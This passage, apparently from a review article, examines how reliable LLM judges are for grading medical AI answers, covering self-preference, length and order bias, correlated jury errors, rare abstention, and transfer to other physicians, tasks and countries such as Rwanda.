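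Self-preference is one form of a wider problem, circularity, in which a model's output is graded by a standard that the same model helped to set. In *CLR-voyance*, one judge, which the paper identifies as Qwen3-32B, was responsible for the rubrics, the reference answers and the grades. The grades also served as the reward for training CLR-voyance-8B. During training, the small model wrote several answers to each question, and the training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

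reward = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1

This formula rewards thoroughness. An extra test or diagnosis gains points if the rubric lists it, and loses points only if it meets one of the few criteria with negative points. CLR-voyance-8B's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-5's 3,000. Under its own judge, CLR-voyance-8B scored 84.9% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%. It led by 21 points on completeness but trailed by three on communication. The researchers say that the reward pushed the model towards exhaustive lists.

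Reward training accounts for only part of the lead. It raised the original Qwen3-8B from 75.3% to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5. The other seven points came from merging the trained weights with the original ones, a step that doesn't use the reward. But the same judge measured that gain too, so it needs an independent check.

The physicians' blind choices only partly support the judge. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons and the family physicians in 48.0%. The two family physicians also disagreed with each other in 69 of the 97 comparisons that both had rated, more often than if they had chosen at random.

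This check wasn't fully independent either. The annotation screen showed physicians the judge's reference answer above the two candidates, which could have favoured a model trained to satisfy that judge. The surgeons' median recorded decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, far too short to read an answer of 8,300 characters, although they may have read the same answer in an earlier comparison. They may have chosen partly at a glance, which would favour longer answers because they look more thorough.

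When Qwen3-32B graded answers with the rubrics, it scored CLR-voyance-8B higher than GPT-5, but when it simply chose the better answer on spine cases, it nearly always picked GPT-5's. The second result comes from only about 22 selected comparisons, but it suggests that CLR-voyance-8B's lead depends on the rubrics as well as on the model that applied them.

AI Consilium was also circular, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote the candidate instructions it would follow as judge and graded its own reports. Physicians' ratings decided which instructions were kept, but there were very few ratings. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS-120B's result may reflect self-preference.

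GPT-OSS-120B came second on the final reports, but it was only about 0.05 points ahead of the fourth-placed model on a 0–3 scale, so a very small bias would be enough to put it there. On the opinions that models wrote before the joint report, it came fourth for reasoning and fifth for conclusions. It is somewhat reassuring that Pombal and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B on HealthBench, although the model strongly favoured its own code on the programming tasks. Regrading the final reports with a judge that hadn't taken part would settle whether bias explains the second place, and would need no new physician labels.

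### Length and order

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher and score 0.59 points more. The effect was larger in conversations, at 1.7 to 3.0 places. The comparison adjusted for the question, the judge, the author and the answer's position. But longer answers may be better, since they can include a warning or follow-up plan that a shorter answer leaves out.

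Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) separated length from usefulness by pairing long answers with unrelated questions. Some judges still gave these answers high scores, although their detail was of no use for the questions asked. Judges don't always favour length, however. On the *CLR-voyance* spine cases, most judges chose GPT-5's much shorter answers.

Length doesn't consistently explain self-preference either. Judges showed less self-preference when their answers to single questions were longer than usual, but more when their conversations were longer.

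Physicians may also favour long answers, and a judge tuned to their preferences can learn the same bias. In *CLR-voyance*, surgeons picked the longer answer in 88.9% of their choices and family physicians in 64.3%. The researchers report that surgeons still preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 after controlling for length. This is hard to establish because whenever both surgeons agreed on a winner between these two models, they chose CLR-voyance-8B, and its answer was longer.

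Order bias is easier to detect and correct. Four of the five judges in *CLR-voyance* chose the first answer about half the time, as they should when the order is random, but GPT-4.1-mini chose it in 67% of the obesity comparisons. A developer can run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a tie if the winner changes, as Pombal and colleagues did. Ansari and colleagues randomised the order, and also adjusting for position did not change their estimate of self-preference. Order bias does not arise when a judge grades one answer at a time.

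### Do the usual remedies work?

Using a judge from a different family should remove most self-preference, provided that no model from the judge's own family is being graded. Switching to another model from the same family probably won't, because models from the same family ranked each other highly. Families can also be less separate than their names suggest, because developers often train models on other companies' outputs. A judge from another family can still favor the kinds of answers that the graded models produce, as Qwen3-32B's preference for GPT-5's answers suggests.

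Hiding the authors' names is easy but offers little protection, since the bias was just as strong without them. A stricter form of blinding would be to have another model rewrite all the answers in one style. None of these studies tried this, and the rewriting could introduce or remove medical errors.

Combining several judges into a jury dilutes the bias of any one of them. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some self-preference remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. A jury can also be unfair to models whose family has no judge on it. Excluding each judge from grading its own family would avoid this, but different judges would then grade different models, so the developer would have to correct for differences in how strictly they grade.

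Juries help less with other errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. A jury of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The divisor is the same one used earlier for several answers to the same case.

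Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

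*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between its judges' errors, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

The medical results fit this pattern. In eight cases, at least one member of the jury that Rouillard and colleagues tested scored a dangerous diagnosis three or more points too high for safety, and in five of those a majority did. The jury's combined score made this error in one more case than o3 did alone. Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini and reached 44% agreement with physicians on the Landmark cases, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because the other two were too strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), taking the median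 score of several judges was not clearly better than using the best single judge on any of seven data sets. But a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best, so a jury may still be safer when there are no labels.

Physician labels can reveal self-preference directly if they cover answers from the judge's own model family and from others. Suppose a judge scores its family's answers 0.1 points above the physicians on average and other models' answers 0.3 points below. The difference of 0.4 points is its self-preference, however strict it is overall. The physicians' ratings in AI Consilium couldn't reveal this because the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had written none of the reports they rated. Buckley and colleagues recommend testing every judge for a preference for its own family, for AI-written answers and for length.

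Small biases take many physician labels to detect. If the gap between a judge's score and a physician's has a standard deviation of about one point across answers, detecting a self-preference of 0.17 points with 80% probability takes more than 500 physician-scored answers from the judge's own model and as many from other models. Developers can reduce the number of labels by first comparing the judge with judges from other model families, then asking physicians to grade the answers on which the judges differ most. Those grades would show which judge agrees better with physicians in the disputed cases, but estimating the average bias would still require a random sample.

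## Does agreement with physicians show that a judge can be relied on?

High agreement shows that a judge usually gives the verdict a particular panel would give on a particular kind of answer. It doesn't show that the judge catches dangerous answers, because these are usually too few to affect the agreement rate. It also doesn't show that the judge would work for other physicians, tasks or countries. Studies from 2026 found both problems, in one case with a judge that agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

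### How severe errors disappear in an average

Suppose physicians pass 800 of 1,000 answers and fail 200, and ten of the failed answers could kill the patient. One judge passes those ten but agrees with the physicians on everything else, so its agreement rate is 99% and its κ is 0.97. A second judge fails all ten but disagrees with the physicians on 50 other answers over minor matters, passing 25 that they failed and failing 25 that they passed. Its agreement rate is 95% and its κ is 0.84. A developer who chose by either measure would pick the first judge, even though it passes every potentially fatal answer. κ adjusts for passes being more common than failures, but it gives a fatal dose and a missing follow-up date equal weight.

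*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The study tested six open models on texts from a German university hospital, and one task was to find errors in letters to cancer patients. Qwen3-235B, with detailed rules in its prompt, caught 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, more than any other judge. MedGemma-27B, with the same kind of prompt, caught only 13%. However, Qwen3-235B had the lowest overall agreement with the experts because it raised so many false alarms. It scored 0.52 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to κ, while the median judge scored about 0.84.

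Even the best judge missed about one serious error in ten, with an interval of 5% to 18%. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers picked this judge for its results on the same letters.

### Judges seldom abstain

A physician who doesn't know a subject well can decline to grade an answer and pass it to a specialist. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured how often LLM judges decline. Its benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for exams. Each question is a sentence with one gap, and five AI models filled in every gap, for a total of 19,000 answers. Ten physicians shared the grading, while nine LLM judges each graded all the answers. A grader could mark an answer as correct or incorrect, or abstain for lack of expertise.

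The researchers measured agreement on 200 questions that all ten physicians graded. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a κ of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. The physicians' average κ, with each compared to the majority of the other nine, was 0.709. This is a fairer benchmark than the usual one, the κ between pairs of physicians, which was only 0.612 and would have made two of the judges seem better than the physicians.

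The table shows how often graders abstained on the questions that physicians considered easiest and hardest. The physicians' abstention rates are medians.

| Grader | κ with the physicians' majority | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 0.709 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
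| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two judges that agreed most with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 gradings each. The two that abstained most were small models that agreed with the physicians least, and they abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The physicians themselves differed a lot in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, the middle half of the panel had abstention rates from 7% to 41%.

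The κ figures don't reflect this difference in caution, because the researchers left out answers on which the grader abstained. A physician's κ covers only the answers that the physician felt able to grade, while Gemini's covers nearly all of them, which makes its near tie somewhat more impressive as a test of knowledge. In a hospital, though, a physician's abstention is a signal to ask someone else, while Gemini's wrong verdicts look the same as its right ones.

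The prompt may be partly responsible. It told the judges they were medical experts and allowed them to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge. The researchers also ran the models at or near their lowest reasoning settings. Philipp and colleagues point out that abstaining more often wouldn't necessarily help. It helps only if a judge abstains mainly on answers it would otherwise have graded wrongly, and the study didn't test this.

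Gemini 3 Flash also rated an older Gemini model's answers 4 to 12 percentage points more favourably than judges from other families did, though part of that gap may be general leniency. Whatever the cause, a judge whose κ is close to the physicians' could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

MedQADE is an easy setting for a judge because the correct answer is a word or short term and the judge sees a reference answer. Caution probably matters more when an answer is several paragraphs about a real patient.

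### The preferred answer need not be the safer one

Some judges are trained on physicians' choices between two answers, and these choices are a poor guide to safety. Clinicians on the MOOVE platform often chose an answer they had scored as no safer than the other. Elhassan and colleagues also ranked the models by clinicians' preferences. GPT-OSS-120B came first, so a judge that reproduced the clinicians' choices perfectly would also put it first. Yet clinicians gave it a negative harmlessness score, which marks misleading or unsafe content, in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom. The models did not all answer the same questions, so some of these differences may come from harder cases.

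To find out what decided the votes, the researchers tried to predict about 5,200 of them from different features of the answers. They measured success by a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. Accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.55, length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and all the features together reached 0.73. The two groups overlap heavily, so each adds only 0.14 to 0.18 to what the other already predicts. The paper calls the second group "surface" features, but this is questionable for completeness, because an answer to the woman on warfarin that left out the bleeding warning would be both incomplete and unsafe.

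In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to explain their choices between models' answers. Clinicians typed in their own questions, read answers from two randomly chosen models and picked one, or chose "tie" or "neither". They made 1,571 such choices but gave written reasons for only 153. About a third of the reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Wu, Wu and colleagues write that clinicians cited detail and clarity more often than accuracy, but this is true only of the two combined, because clarity alone came up less often than accuracy.

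Clinicians who gave these reasons may still have cared about accuracy, because when both answers are accurate, they have to choose on some other basis. "Detail" can also be medically important, as when one clinician praised an answer for covering patients who also had psoriasis. But the median clinician spent 55 seconds on a pair of answers that typically totaled about 8,000 characters, which is too little time to read both in full, let alone check them. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

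Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing any vote for an answer that the same clinician had scored as less accurate or more harmful. This would affect at most about 6% of the votes they analysed in detail, and would not change the much larger number in which the clinician scored both answers the same for safety. A developer who wants a judge to assess safety should tune and test it on separate safety scores from physicians.

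### Do physicians miss fewer dangerous answers?

Physicians can also overlook danger, and in one study they did so more often than LLM judges. The LLM jury in Johannesburg scored 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses at least three points higher for safety than the panels did. The second group of physicians, who re-scored a sample of the diagnoses, made the same severe error in 16.7% of cases. Rouillard and colleagues estimate a probability of about 96% that the physicians' true error rate is higher than the jury's.

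The physicians re-scored only 30 diagnoses, not all of them dangerous. The published figures are consistent with the physicians making two errors on 12 dangerous diagnoses and the jury making four on 95. If the physicians had made one fewer error, their error rate would have been 8.3% and the probability would have dropped to about 85%.

The jury was also stricter than the panels, while the re-scoring physicians were much closer to the panels in strictness. A strict grader rarely calls a dangerous diagnosis safe, and one that gave every diagnosis a 1 would never do so. A fair comparison would also count how often each grader called a safe diagnosis dangerous, or adjust the jury and the re-scoring physicians to be equally strict.

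Some of the severe errors may reflect missing information or mistakes by the original panel rather than poor grading. The jury and the re-scoring physicians saw the panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the full case. In one case, the panel considered a diagnosis risky because doctors manage a stroke differently in a younger patient, but the jury did not have the patient's age. In another, the jury was right and the panel was wrong, because the panel marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis when tuberculosis was on the list.

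The study suggests that having a physician re-check an AI's diagnosis from a summary is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because physicians working from the same limited information also missed dangerous cases. The study is too small, however, to show that judges are safer than physicians.

### Transfer to another country

The main test of judges in a low-income country is the Rwandan study mentioned earlier, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), in which the best judge matched clinicians on four of 11 criteria. The study used questions from community health workers and about 3,000 answers by local clinicians and five AI models. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with two scoring each answer and then discussing it until their scores were no more than a point apart. The five LLM judges received the full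 rubric and four examples with human scores.

A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95% probability. The last column shows how much further each judge was from the clinicians' average in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's most widely spoken language, than in English.

| Judge | Criteria matched (of 11) | Overall strictness | Change in gap in Kinyarwanda |
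| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | close to clinicians | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | more lenient | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | much stricter | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | much more lenient | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | more lenient | −0.13 |

Four of the five judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, although the change for Gemini could be due to chance. Only 108 of the 524 questions were in Kinyarwanda.

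A judge can have the same average as the clinicians and still disagree with them about most individual answers. Across all criteria, the κ between a judge and a clinician averaged 0.22, compared with 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between judges. The discussions presumably raised agreement between clinicians. The judges agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

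The judges failed most clearly on potential for demographic bias, which covers unfair treatment by age, gender, ethnicity or income. Nearly every judge gave a perfect score to nearly every answer, while the clinicians saw possible bias in some of them. The clinicians may have been wrong in some cases, since the study had no reference other than their agreed view. But a judge that gives every answer a 5 provides no information about bias. A score correction can't fix this, because it would only replace every 5 with the same lower number. Fine-tuning on local labels might help, but the study didn't try it.

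Combining judges into juries helped little. The best of three juries matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched them on only one criterion.

The results also conflict with those from Johannesburg, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was part of the jury and scored diagnoses lower than the specialists did. In Rwanda, the same model was more lenient than the clinicians on eight of 11 criteria. A correction fitted in Johannesburg would raise Gemini's scores, but on most criteria in Rwanda they would need to be lowered. The two studies also used different rubrics and answers, so the country may not be the cause of the difference.

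Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. They think the rubric may explain much of the difference. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria often check specific details, such as whether an answer names a drug and its dose, while the Rwandan rubric used scores for broad qualities such as "understanding of local context". Rwandan clinicians could test this explanation by writing specific yes-or-no criteria for the same questions.

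### Transfer to another task or format

Pakull and colleagues tested whether a judge that works in one format also works in others. Their judges scored summaries of medical reports and nursing notes on several criteria, compared pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in patient letters. The researchers ran each model with a plain prompt, with detailed rules and with graded examples, and also tried combining several models.

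They then asked what would have changed if a well-performing judge had replaced the experts:

- For single scores, the judge gave a different rating in 57.2% of cases.
- For pairs, it changed the winner in 41.7% of cases.
- For letters, it missed 10.2% of serious errors, as described above.

Many of the changes behind the first figure were small, and experts also differ from one another, so it is less worrying than it sounds. On the report summaries, the benchmark for human graders was an average error of about half a point. But random disagreement would go in both directions, and the judge's mostly didn't. On a five-point scale, it rated the conciseness of report summaries 1.3 points too high and the thoroughness of nursing summaries a point too low. It rated usefulness half a point too high for report summaries and slightly too low for nursing summaries.

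The changed winners would have affected a hospital's decisions more directly. Each pair contained one discharge summary written by a human and one by an AI model. The experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of pairs and the AI summary in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the AI summary in 33.7%, so a hospital that relied on it would overestimate how often AI summaries are better.

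Good results in one format didn't carry over to another. Depending on the model and prompt, chance-corrected agreement with the experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 for scoring and from 0.52 to 0.88 for finding errors, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 for comparing pairs. No prompt improved results in all three formats for any model. Detailed rules made every model's scores less accurate but helped four of the six find more errors. Graded examples improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, but they raised one model's error detection rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15.

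Each format used different texts, so it's unclear how much of this comes from the format and how much from the documents. All the texts and experts came from one hospital, and the study tested only open models because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside servers. Closed models might do better, although the best judge in the Rwanda study was a closed model and still failed on most criteria.

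### Can another panel's labels replace the first?

Buckley and colleagues suggest a solution to the problem of transfer but have not tested it. PrecepTron learned a panel's standard from a few dozen to a few hundred scored answers, so a developer could train another version on a different panel's scores. The new panel could consist of specialists instead of generalists, or of local physicians who score a small part of a national benchmark to adapt it to their region.

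A test would need two panels that score the same answers. The developer would train one judge on each panel's scores, then compare both judges with both panels on new cases. If judge A agrees with panel A on 80% of answers and with panel B on 70%, and judge B shows the reverse, the training has captured what distinguishes the panels. If both judges agree equally well with both panels, the choice of panel makes no practical difference. The surgeons and family physicians in *CLR-voyance* would suit this test because they wanted different things from an answer. On HealthBench the effect might be small, since differences between physicians explained little of the variation in their verdicts.

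Swapping the panel changes whose standard the judge applies, but it doesn't show which standard is better. A tuned judge inherits its panel's biases, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge. They used PrecepTron to regrade answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had learned from, and reproduced the main findings of all five. This shows that the judge can stand in for the original panels, but it doesn't independently confirm the findings, because if a panel scored AI answers too high, a judge tuned to it would too.

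In another of their experiments, GPT-5 diagnosed cases from only the opening words, and PrecepTron graded thousands of the responses without a physician. PrecepTron gave full marks to the diagnoses for one case that began "A 70-year-old woman". The researchers call this a borderline judgement and suggest that it may reflect the leniency of the physician whose scores the judge had learned. A judge trained on a lenient physician's scores can repeat that leniency in every study that uses it, whereas the physician affects only the answers they grade.

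Local labels could introduce biases as well as remove them. The Rwandan clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians much more strongly than most of the judges favoured answers from their own model family. The clinicians may have recognised good local advice or simply liked a familiar style. A judge trained on their scores would learn the preference in either case.

### What to check before relying on a judge

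The first requirement is a set of local labels from physicians who know the patients and the health system. They should grade answers from the AI system being evaluated, in the language and format in which the judge will be used. The Rwandan study paid about $9 per clinician evaluation of an answer, so having two clinicians grade 100 held-out answers would cost about $1,800.

Users should then look at each criterion separately, because an overall figure would have hidden the judges' failure on demographic bias. They should also check whether the judge's scores vary between answers and whether its errors mostly go in one direction. Breaking down the results by specialty can matter just as much. On MOOVE, clinicians found AI answers inaccurate or harmful in 89.9% of cases involving heart tracings (ECGs), but in only 3.6% of reproductive health cases. A test made up mainly of reproductive health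 cases would have included very few bad answers for the judge to score.

A judge's miss rate on severe errors should be measured separately, and a small test set contains too few of them to do this. If a judge catches all 59 dangerous answers in a test set, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 5%. When one answer in 100 is dangerous, physicians would have to read about 5,900 randomly chosen answers to find 59. Collecting dangerous answers from incident reports and weaker models is quicker, as is planting errors in good answers, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Physicians should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, since these could contain kinds of errors that nobody thought to collect. False alarms should be reported too, because a judge that fails every answer would miss no dangerous ones.

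The share of dangerous answers a judge catches and the share of safe answers it flags both matter if the judge decides which answers a physician reads, a use that Pakull et al. and Collaco et al. consider more realistic than replacing physicians. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the safe ones. Physicians would read 2,070 answers instead of 10,000, and ten dangerous answers would reach patients without a physician reading them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without the judge. If physicians would otherwise read a random 2,070 answers, they would find only about 21 of the 100 dangerous ones.

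Users should check a judge again whenever they change it, even if the change looks minor. MedQADE requested Gemini 3 Flash through the name "gemini-flash-latest", so the same code could call a different model after an update. Users should record the exact model version and prompt, and run the judge several times before blaming an update for a difference, because some verdicts change by chance. In the German audit, repeated runs of the same judge disagreed on about 6% to 10% of the error-detection items.

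Evaluators can check a new judge on answers that physicians have already labelled. Checking the judge after the evaluated model changes takes more work, because the old labels describe the old model's answers and physicians have to grade a fresh sample.
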